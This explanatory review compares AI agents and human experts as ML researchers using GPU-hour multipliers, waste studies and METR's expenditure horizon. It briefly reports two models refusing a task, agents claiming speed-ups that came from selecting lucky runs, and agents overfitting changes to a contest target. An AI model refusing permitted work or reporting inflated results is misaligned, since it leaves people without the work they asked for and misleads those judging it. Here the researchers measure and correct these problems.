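The compute multiplier compares how many GPU hours two researchers needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach the score / model's GPU hours to reach the score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn measure how long the stronger one took to reach the weaker one's final score, and compare that with the weaker one's full budget of 40 hours. If the expert finishes a task with 70 points and a strong model first reaches 70 after 16 hours, the model's compute multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5. If a weak model finishes with 55 points, which the expert had passed after 5 hours, its multiplier is 5/40 = 0.125.

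The performance multiplier ignores how fast anyone got there and compares only final scores:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. If the naive score is 40 and the strong model finishes with 74 points, the strong model's performance multiplier is 34/30 = 1.13, and the weak model's is 15/30 = 0.5.

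The compute multiplier has the advantage of depending only on when each attempt passed a given score, so replacing the scores with their logarithms would not change it. That replacement would change the performance multiplier, which also depends on how bad the naive solution is.

But a single baseline can only measure models near its own level. Every attempt that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same compute multiplier. An attempt that beats the expert gets credit for reaching the expert's score early but not for any improvement after that. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They then multiply the result by that reference's efficiency relative to the experts. If a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as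 efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95.

They estimate each link from models that can be measured against both neighbouring references. The links vary up to ninefold between tasks, and their intervals include the uncertainty this adds to the conversion. Comparing every model directly with the experts gave a similar trend, so the chain doesn't seem to cause it.

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change of pace.

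Much of the difference probably arises because best-so-far curves flatten over time. In the example above, the expert gained 15 points in the first 5 hours and needed another 35 hours for the next 15. A small improvement in a model's final score therefore corresponds to many more GPU hours where the expert's curve is flat than where it is steep. Recent models finish near the expert's level, where the curve is flat, so their compute multipliers could accelerate even if their scores kept improving at the old pace. Newer models may also find the same solutions in fewer experiments. Either way, the 3.0 months describes how quickly models are getting better at saving GPU hours, and the quality of their results after 40 hours has improved much more slowly.

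### The spread after 40 GPU hours

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average number of experiments a Researcher proposed in one attempt, including those the monitor rejected.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) | Experiments proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
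| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 |
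| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 85 |

A multiplier of 0.12 means that the expert baseline needed roughly 5 GPU hours to match what GPT-5 achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours to match the experts' final results. Although the two models had the same hardware, budget and Coder, they differed by a factor of 19 in how efficiently they used the GPU and by a factor of about 2 in final score. On these tasks, GPU hours would have been almost no help in predicting which attempt was better.

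The number of experiments predicts results little better than GPU hours do. GPT-4 proposed more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5.5, while the best human experts proposed twice as many as the best models and got results close to those of the models. In another test, Opus 4.8 worked alone and wrote its own code within the same 40 hours. It did about three times as many training runs as it had through the Coder, but its compute multiplier was not detectably different (0.80 instead of 0.84).

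The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. A model's multiplier on one task is often ten or a hundred times its multiplier on another, so a different set of eight could have changed every figure in the table, probably in the same direction. This is why Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the value for any one model. The order of the top four is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one task, but scoring every model on the remaining seven left their figures nearly unchanged, at 2.25 and 1.68.

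Jaffe and Sherburn also report a large variance in experts' scores at equal GPU hours. The expert row in the table doesn't show this variance because it includes only the best attempt on each task, out of three on average. If experts' scores are normally distributed, the best of three is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, partly through skill and partly through luck. The models' figures don't get this boost because they are averages over six attempts. Opus 5.5 has therefore beaten a higher standard than the typical expert's score.

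However, the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments in the best human attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the experiment's description left something out. Rejections used no GPU hours, and across all experts they fell by 69% from the first ten GPU hours to the last ten.

### Who still improves late in the budget

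Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their test score after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. By luck alone, a researcher whose experiments got no better over the 40 hours would get the best result in the last 10 about 25% of the time. GPT-5 did no better than that, but Fable 5.1 improved late much more often, which suggests that it was using earlier results to choose better experiments.

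*PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents fine-tune small language models, also found that the value of extra time depends on the agent. The small models averaged 7.5% before any training, and agents raised this to 10–12% within an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped these runs because the agents often stopped well before ten hours.

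A shorter test would have ranked the models on TasteVal in nearly the same order. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every attempt at 10 GPU hours, the models' ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the final one. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cut-off from 10 hours upwards. These results are plausible given how far apart the models are, but they don't show that a short test can separate two models of similar ability.

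*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models equal time and hardware to improve the software that trains and runs AI systems. Each model had one run at each of 25 tasks, with 12 or 24 hours per task. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, but Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point and won 17 tasks to Astra's six. The best score improved during the second half in 135 of the 150 runs. If each run had been a series of equally good random tries, that would have happened only about half the time.

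Average rank scores in the final ranking ranged from 91.2 for Opus 5.5 to 8.0 for GLM 5.3 Flash. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. On one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash beat Opus 5.5 by 2%, which counted as much in the ranking as a much larger win would have.

### What stronger researchers do with the hours

Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed transcripts and found that older models such as o1 spent most of their hours adjusting the settings of the first solution that worked. To see how general this was, they had Fable 5.0 classify 540 submissions from 18 models. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published components in a new way, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component. Most submissions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most above 0.5 were composed. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed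 and 8% modified.

None of the submissions contained a component new to the literature. Fable 5.0 also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient tenth of attempts. Good results on TasteVal therefore came from choosing and adapting known ideas. The tasks may reward this more than other research does, since 40 hours is a short time to invent a method and make it work.

The experts behind the best human attempts had some habits that the models lacked. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, so it was more likely to mistake noise for improvement. The experts usually changed one thing per experiment and gave up on unpromising ones early, cancelling 5.4 experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 put several training runs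 into each experiment and cancelled 0.6 experiments per attempt, mostly because of bugs. Since Fable 5.1 still did about as well as the best experts, it must have made up for these weaknesses elsewhere, and it might do even better if it adopted the experts' habits.

Predicting results is another way to save GPU hours, because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts and asked models to predict each validation score from the experiment's description and the preceding results. The simplest guess is that the score will be the same as the previous one. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error of that guess and the minimum possible given random variation. Models' predictions have improved steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain in compute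 multipliers comes from better prediction.

### More reasoning with the same GPU hours

TasteVal doesn't count inference compute against the budget, so Jaffe and Sherburn could use it to test whether inference compute substitutes for experiment compute. They ran Opus 5.0 on six of the tasks at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

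The compute multiplier rose at each step. Under the fourth setting, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary maximum effort, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain from this last step could be zero. Final scores rose only slightly. In the overall results, the multipliers for these two settings are 2.11 and 1.29, which would be a larger gain, but those figures appear to come from different sets of tasks.

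The model's behaviour changed in ways that could plausibly save GPU hours. Before an experiment, it often wrote down a numerical prediction and the results that would lead it to stop early. It also searched the literature more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.25 at ordinary maximum effort.

Extra reasoning helped much less when He and colleagues asked agents to model players of a word game. The two results are compatible if thinking is most useful when experiments are scarce. An agent on TasteVal can run only one experiment at a time, and each takes a noticeable part of the budget, so choosing experiments well saves more of it. Equal GPU hours therefore don't guarantee equal resources, because they don't include the thinking a researcher does between experiments.

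### Busy GPUs and useful work

TasteVal measures which experiments people choose, but it doesn't capture the waste from idle GPUs, because idle time doesn't use up the budget, though it would on a rented machine. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured both idle time and unnecessary experiments by giving agents questions with known answers and timing how long the agents took.

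One task asks which of nine new optimisers a team should adopt. An optimiser passes if training with it takes at most 25% longer than with the current one and reaches a loss at least 0.005 lower by step 1,000. It is clear within half an hour that eight of the nine will fail. An engineer who stopped those eight early could finish in 4.0 hours on four GPUs. Opus 5.5 completed all 50 training runs listed in the files and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so a utilisation dashboard would have made the hardware look very well used, although most of the work couldn't have changed the answer.

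Across nine tasks and eight models, agents spent 52% of the GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. GPU time is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time from the agent's start to its answer or the end of its last job, whichever came later. Of the 24 attempts that kept the GPUs busy at least 90% of the time, 16 still took at least 1.25 times as long as a careful schedule.

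Idle time can also make GPU hours differ between attempts that run exactly the same experiments. On a task about filtering training data, Opus 5.5 completed the same 16 training runs in each of three attempts. The fastest attempt held four GPUs for 1.7 hours and the slowest held them for 3.7 hours, including a two-hour gap in which no training ran. The slowest attempt used about twice as many GPU hours as the fastest without yielding any more information.

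To get agents to use the hardware more, Pakhomov and colleagues added a sentence asking two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to keep every GPU busy until all the runs had finished. In other attempts, they provided a scheduler that started waiting jobs automatically. The table shows how the GPU time was divided. The last row is the time left after subtracting the other rows.

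| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | Given a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing ready to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Needed work | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

Both remedies reduced idle time as intended, but the agents filled almost all of the recovered time with unneeded work. On the optimiser task, three of the six attempts without either remedy launched fewer than the 50 available runs. With either remedy, every attempt launched 49 or 50. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brilliantov's team in which reminders about low hardware use reduced agents' scores on machine-learning tasks.

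A different remedy worked much better. The agent first wrote a plan stating what each job was for and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. A program then ran the jobs and called the agent only when a result needed judgement. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time compared with a careful schedule. Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned the program on the same nine tasks, so it may work less well on new ones.

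The 52% comes from nine designs that Pakhomov and colleagues selected from 28 because waste persisted on them despite the sentence and the scheduler, so it doesn't estimate how much GPU time agents use well in general. The study also simulated the GPUs by replaying recorded training runs at their original speed. This made hundreds of attempts affordable but limited agents to jobs that somebody had run before. The comparison schedules also used some information that gave them an unfair advantage, such as how long each job would take.

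People waste GPU time too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's cluster, which found that successful training jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their loss was already within 0.1% of its lowest value. Some of that time may have been worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance how low the loss will go.

Even in a well-run project, GPUs can be busy for much less time than jobs hold them. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents improved a language model after its initial training. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the 3,315 available GPU hours, but Pakhomov and colleagues report that the GPUs registered as busy only about 75% of the time. The utilization reading was below 10% for 155 GPU hours because each training step had to wait for the longest response in its batch. GPUs spent less than 1% of the time waiting for an agent, so the agents'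 decisions were not the main problem.

ComputeWise found that an average agent spent 52% of its GPU hours on needed work, so eliminating all the waste would give 1.9 times as much needed work per GPU hour. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the 19-fold difference between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 on TasteVal. Most of that difference probably comes from how the models decide what to try, though the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

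### From one GPU to a research project

TasteVal is an unusually favourable setting for comparing researchers, and its results may not apply to research that has no clear score, needs many GPUs, or starts without a fixed problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested directly how much the score matters. They made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher had no validation data and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The models therefore kept 49% and 40% of their efficiency, respectively. With only four tasks, the intervals are wide (19–104% and 13–110%), and both include 100%, which would mean no change.

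Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden scores poorly. The human experts could see the score as they worked, so these multipliers understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't. The gap between the two models remained large, which is some evidence that differences in taste don't depend on having a clean score.

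In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents the same language model, which had learned to predict text but not to answer questions, and asked each to turn it into the best assistant it could. Each agent could use up to 1,000 GPU hours over six days on a shared cluster. People then compared the finished assistants without knowing which was which, and the researchers also tested them on 20 benchmarks.

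The agents had equal budgets but used different amounts of them, and the amount used didn't predict their results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU hours, yet people rated its assistant above those of Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had each used about 1,000. One reason may be that the first improvements took little compute and mattered a lot. The original model hadn't learned to end an answer, so any competent training would have made it much more useful. Each agent also made only one attempt, and with ten agents a correlation between hours and ratings would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment can rule out a very close relation between hours and quality but not a moderate one.

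Whether additional GPU hours improved the assistants also depended on how quality was measured. After the first round, the agents received people's votes on their assistants and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten assistants then moved closer to NVIDIA's own in people's ratings, adjusted for length and formatting. Benchmark results barely changed, and the changes on the two measures were unrelated (correlation −0.19).

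The hours in TasteVal are also serial, because the Researcher has one GPU and runs one experiment at a time. A compute multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching a score in half the time on the same machine, not in the same time with half as many machines. Forty GPUs running for one hour provide as many GPU hours as one GPU running for 40 hours, but they allow only one round of experiments, so a researcher can't use the first results to choose the next experiments. A researcher who is good at learning from each result loses some of that advantage on a large cluster, while one who is good at planning many experiments at once may gain. Experiments on one GPU also can't show who is best at judging methods whose benefits appear only at a larger scale.

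All of these tests give the researcher a problem, but choosing the problem may matter more than any later step. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement with experts is a weaker test than a real outcome because the experts might be wrong, but these results show little sign of the advantage over people that the best models have on TasteVal.

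There is also a limit to what any experiment with equal GPU hours can prove. It shows how much quality varies when hours don't, and this can't show that hours are unimportant. The compute multiplier even assumes that they matter, because it treats better taste and more hours as substitutes. How well hours would predict results outside the experiment depends on how much researchers differ in each. Suppose that taste multiplies hours to give effective compute, and that the two vary independently. Then

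share of variation due to hours = variance of log hours / (variance of log hours + variance of log taste)

The compute multipliers of the 20 models have a standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of 3.4. The results of Chen and colleagues happen to imply the same spread in hardware between otherwise similar papers. If GPU hours varied as much as that hardware, hours and taste would each account for half of the variation in effective compute. But the 20 models include GPT-4 and others that nobody would now choose for this work. The five best models typically differ by a factor of only 1.4, and among them hours would account for 93% of the variation.

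The same experiment can thus suggest that GPU hours are a weak guide when researchers differ greatly in skill and a strong one when they are nearly equal. The calculation covers only effective compute on a fixed problem, so it leaves out the choice of problem and luck, which also affect a published paper. For human researchers, the important unknown is how much they differ in taste, and TasteVal's 24 experts, about three per task, are too few to estimate this reliably.

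## What human and AI researchers spend

TasteVal gave people and models the same 40 GPU hours. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an attempt at $9,123 for a human expert and $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, including GPU time at $2.50 an hour. At that price, the 40 hours cost $100, about 1% of the expert's total and 35% of the model's.

A project's cost profile is how its spending divides among labour, inference compute and experiment compute. The GPU hours that researchers report usually measure only experiment compute. How well they indicate the effort behind a project depends on how much was spent on labour and inference, which differs greatly between people and AI agents.

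### Cost profiles in five cases

Labour made up most of the cost of the human attempts in TasteVal. The median expert worked for 67 hours, or about $8,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Most of the remaining $1,000 or so probably paid for the Coder, the AI agent that wrote and ran the experiments.

Opus 5.5's attempts had no labour costs. About $182 went on model fees for Opus, the Coder and the monitors. These fees depend heavily on how the software divides the work. When Opus 4.8 both designed the experiments and wrote the code, its model fees fell from $190 to $101 per attempt, with no detectable loss of efficiency. That change alone would raise the GPU share of its costs from about a third to a half.

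Both human and AI researchers have worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first appeared. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most prolific human contributors, who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent about $3,000–4,000 on GPUs. For the six records that METR asked about in detail, the contributors estimated an average of 24 hours' work per record, worth $3,600 at $150 an hour. If those six are typical, GPU time made up 6–8% of the cost of a record. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

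METR's own agents had continuous access to 32 H100s for the same problem, and experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

The greatest imbalance between token and GPU costs comes from ComputeWise, where Pakhomov and colleagues had Opus 5.5 choose among nine optimisers. The model used about $2 of tokens and held four simulated GPUs for 19 hours. Real GPUs would have cost about $520 at the study's price of $6.88 per GPU-hour.

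| Case | Labour | Inference compute | Experiment compute | Total spending per dollar of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, human expert | nearly 90% | about 10% | 1% | $91 |
| NanoGPT, two human contributors | 92–94% | not counted | 6–8% | $12–16 |
| TasteVal, Opus 5.5 | none | 65% | 35% | $2.80 |
| NanoGPT, most of METR's agents | not counted | 10–30% | 70–90% | $1.10–1.40 |
| ComputeWise, one run of Opus 5.5 | not counted | under 1% | over 99% | $1.00 |

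Experts in TasteVal worked about 1.7 hours for each GPU hour they used. Model fees for Opus 5.5's attempts were about $4.50 per GPU hour, and tokens for the ComputeWise run cost less than three cents per GPU hour. Comparing these projects by GPU hours would treat a week of an expert's attention and a few dollars' worth of tokens as the same amount of effort.

The relative cost of researchers' time and GPU hours also determines which is worth saving. An hour of a TasteVal expert's time costs as much as 48 GPU hours, so an expert may save money by running a wasteful experiment to avoid an hour of thought. High GPU use by a human team can therefore reflect expensive staff.

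Agents usually have the opposite incentive. With the program that Pakhomov and colleagues wrote to make agents plan their experiments, Opus 5.5's tokens typically cost between $5 and $15 a run, depending on the task. Across the Claude models they tested, the program freed up to 57 GPU hours a run, worth $394 at their GPU price.

It is less clear whether extra thinking is worth its cost on TasteVal, where experiments need only one GPU. Making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran raised the total cost of an attempt by 53% and compute efficiency by an estimated 38%. If spending accumulates evenly, reaching the same score with the extra thinking would cost about 11% more (1.53/1.38). By a rough calculation from Jaffe and Sherburn's averages, the extra thinking would break even at a GPU price of about $5 an hour, or $2.50 if every experiment needed two GPUs. The efficiency gain is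 uncertain and could be zero.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve equal improvement on a problem. Above that budget, people are more cost-effective. The cost of a complete attempt doesn't show whether people or agents offer better value at a smaller or larger budget.

To find it, an evaluator first draws a curve of the agent's score against its total spending, including the cost of its experiments. A second curve shows the score that people reach for the same money. If the agent starts faster but flattens sooner, the curves cross. METR's later review of capability measures gives the formal definition. With *s*_A(*x*) for the agent's score after spending *x* and *s*_H(*x*) for the human score,

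expenditure horizon = largest *x* at which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)

The table shows two invented agents that try to speed up a program. People gain 1% for every $2,500 they spend. Agent A's gain grows with the square root of its spending, while agent B gains 1% from its first $100 and nothing after that.

| Spending | People | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 1.00% |
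| $625 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| $2,500 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.00% | 1.00% |

Both agents have an expenditure horizon of $2,500, but B is clearly more useful. METR's alternative measure, the cost saving, reflects this:

cost saving = largest value of [*s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*x*)) − *x*]

Here *s*_H⁻¹ converts a score into the amount people would have to spend to reach it. Agent B spends $100 to reach 1%, which would take $2,500 of human labour, so it saves $2,400. Agent A's saving peaks once it has spent $625, when it has found a gain that people would need $1,250 to match. Beyond that point each dollar buys more from people than from A, so a sensible manager would switch to people then, long before the curves cross. The calculation assumes that the agent's work doesn't make later human progress harder.

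METR considers the cost saving closer to an agent's economic value but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. Both measures require a problem with a clear score and fairly steady returns to effort. They also compare people working alone with agents working alone, although a person with an agent's help may do better than either.

### What a 1% speed-up costs people

To apply the measure to NanoGPT, METR needed to know how much human labor went into making training faster. The two contributors estimated that the six records took 142 hours in total and improved training speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, including failed attempts. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%.

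The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own figures, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 to correct for the difference. This gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The interviews and the model's estimates aren't independent evidence for this price, because the interviews were used to correct the estimates. The 95% interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which alone allows a price from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. For one of the six, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the model estimated about seven.

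METR thinks the human cost is probably higher than its estimate. One contributor spent about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. That is more than the average time the two contributors reported working on a record. The estimate also excludes the work behind published papers that inspired some of the records, and the time people spent on failed attempts to set one. Adding GPU spending, roughly $300 per record, would change the estimate much less.

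The price also depends on which ideas are left to try. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost about $200 during roughly the first 18 records, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques. An original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% as an imported one. But from January 2025, the cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR treats the human curve as a straight line over this range.

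### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which trained the network in 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000 in model fees and GPU time. The models could time their solutions as often as they liked. Because training times vary by chance, METR afterwards did at least 40 reruns of every solution that a model claimed was an improvement.

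GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished on re-testing because they had used GPU hours to select lucky runs. Both therefore have a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between about $600 and $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%.

At METR's rate, people would need about $3,750 to produce Opus 4.8's improvement. If the run used its full $10,000, it cost more than two and a half times as much as equivalent human work. When it had spent $3,300, however, the agent had matched what people would achieve with the same amount.

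These horizons depend strongly on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the last two rows, the human cost quadruples and the horizons roughly quadruple too. The agents' curves are nearly flat in that range, so the human and agent curves cross at about the agent's final speed-up multiplied by the human cost per 1%. If human work is cheap, people overtake an agent before it has found most of its gains, and the horizon falls sharply. At $1,000 per 1%, even the order of the two models changes.

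METR also doesn't expect better use of GPUs to change the horizons much, because the curves are flat. It suspects that the agents ran many unnecessary experiments because they always had 32 GPUs available. Eliminating those experiments would shift an agent's curve to the left without raising it, and a flat curve would still cross the human line in almost the same place. The cost saving would increase while the expenditure horizon barely changed, so the horizon is a poor measure of wasted GPU time.

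The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's measured speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the model found by examining its own timing logs. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the contest's target, worked only because the agent had fitted them to that exact target. The published horizons include the gains from the rejected changes.

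### The apple-picking model

An agent that beats people on a small budget may not make large gains even if it is run many times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that helps to pick apples quickly but can't reach the higher branches.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and a robot can reach 100 of them. The robot charges $20 per apple. A person can reach every apple but charges $100 each. For $2,000, the robot picks all 100 apples it can reach, while the person picks 20. Spending more on the robot, or on a second robot of the same design, yields no more apples. The person catches up at $10,000, which is the robot's expenditure horizon.

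Earlier work by people doesn't have to change this comparison. If they have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot has only 50 left, but people also need about twice as long to find each remaining apple, so matching the robot would still cost them about $10,000. Earlier work by robots does change the comparison, because robots pick only the low apples. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a version posted on a discussion forum, makes this point by saying that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans.

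In the NanoGPT runs, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly by recombining a few settings. The agent in ResearchGym was similarly repetitive. More GPU hours let such an agent test more thoroughly the ideas it keeps returning to, but don't lead it to try a wider range.

The newer agents' speed-ups grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their spending, at least into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of spending added about the same gain. Human gains, which grow linearly with spending, would still overtake the agents' eventually, but the steady improvement suggests that some ideas are expensive for agents to find rather than out of reach.

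It is also unclear how much of the possible improvement can come from easy ideas. In an earlier note, METR classified the speedrun's first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas produced a 21-fold speed-up, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Agents limited to such ideas could therefore contribute a great deal to a young project, but they would have less left to find in a mature one. After the first 20 records, a third of the records used ideas invented in the contest, compared with one of the first 20 (Muon).

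The same note found four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four used shallow or moderate ideas, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human records. Nobody has published how many attempts failed before these successes, how much the people directed the agents, or how much compute the agents used, so we can't use these records to estimate the resources an agent's contribution required.

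In March 2026, the forum version estimated from a loose reading of the evidence that agents could advance a problem by about a month of professional work before stalling. The NanoGPT result published four months later was a much smaller horizon of $3,300, or 22 hours of labour at $150 an hour. Part of the difference may be due to the starting point, record 78, which already included agents' work. The model predicts that this lowers the returns.

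Under the apple-picking model, each generation of agents produces a one-time jump in progress. Further progress from agents alone would require more capable AI models, because running more copies or adding GPU hours would mostly repeat the same search.

### Why TasteVal finds no crossing

In two benchmarks that METR cites, agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. These are *RE-Bench*, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, and *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate published papers. METR later used such crossing curves to measure ability. RE-Bench's comparison by expenditure left out the cost of experiments, which METR's NanoGPT estimate includes for agents.

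Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four TasteVal tasks and found no crossing on any of them. Opus 5.5 outscored the best human expert at lower cost on all four. If its score doesn't fall with further spending, its horizon on these tasks must exceed the cost of the expert's attempt, which averaged about $9,000.

The choice of problem seems to have mattered more than the model's age, because Opus 4.8 took part in both METR's study and TasteVal with very different results. On NanoGPT, people overtook it at $3,300. Across all eight TasteVal tasks, it roughly equalled the best experts' final scores for about $190 in model fees plus GPU time. The newer Opus 5.5 came out after METR's study, but a newer model can't explain the difference in Opus 4.8's results.

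The TasteVal tasks were new, while dozens of contributors had spent nearly two years improving the NanoGPT program. TasteVal contestants therefore start with all the easy improvements still available, and agents make those cheaply. The experts were also new to the tasks, whereas METR's cost figure for humans comes from people who knew the NanoGPT code very well.

The 40-hour cap could also hide a later point where people overtake agents. Both stop at the same number of GPU hours, though their spending differs greatly, so nobody observed what either would do with a budget several times larger. If the apple-picking model is right, people might eventually overtake Opus 5.5 on these tasks too. However, Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence in the pooled curves that more GPU hours would put the expert baseline ahead.

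The comparison also depends on which experts are chosen. The 78 records are the successes of a self-selected group over a long period, while TasteVal's baseline is the best of about three people on each task. A crossing therefore applies only to one agent, one problem and one group of people. When agents are ahead at every budget, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score, which still gives a finite answer.

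### What to include in the bill

The thirtyfold cost difference between experts and Opus 5.5 depends on several accounting choices. The table shows the difference recalculated from Jaffe and Sherburn's averages, with one assumption changed at a time. The ten hours of supervision are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Expert | Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $9,123 | $282 | 32 |
| Salary of $150 an hour instead of $119 | $11,200 | $282 | 40 |
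| GPU price of $6.88 an hour instead of $2.50 | $9,298 | $457 | 20 |
| Ten hours of expert supervision for the agent | $9,123 | $1,472 | 6 |
| Thirty hours of task design added to both | $12,693 | $3,852 | 3 |
| Three expert attempts paid for to get the best one | $27,369 | $282 | 97 |

The appropriate wage depends on who would otherwise do the work. METR uses $150 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. If a company would otherwise assign the work to a much better-paid senior researcher, it would calculate a longer expenditure horizon from the same agent runs, unless that researcher also worked proportionally faster.

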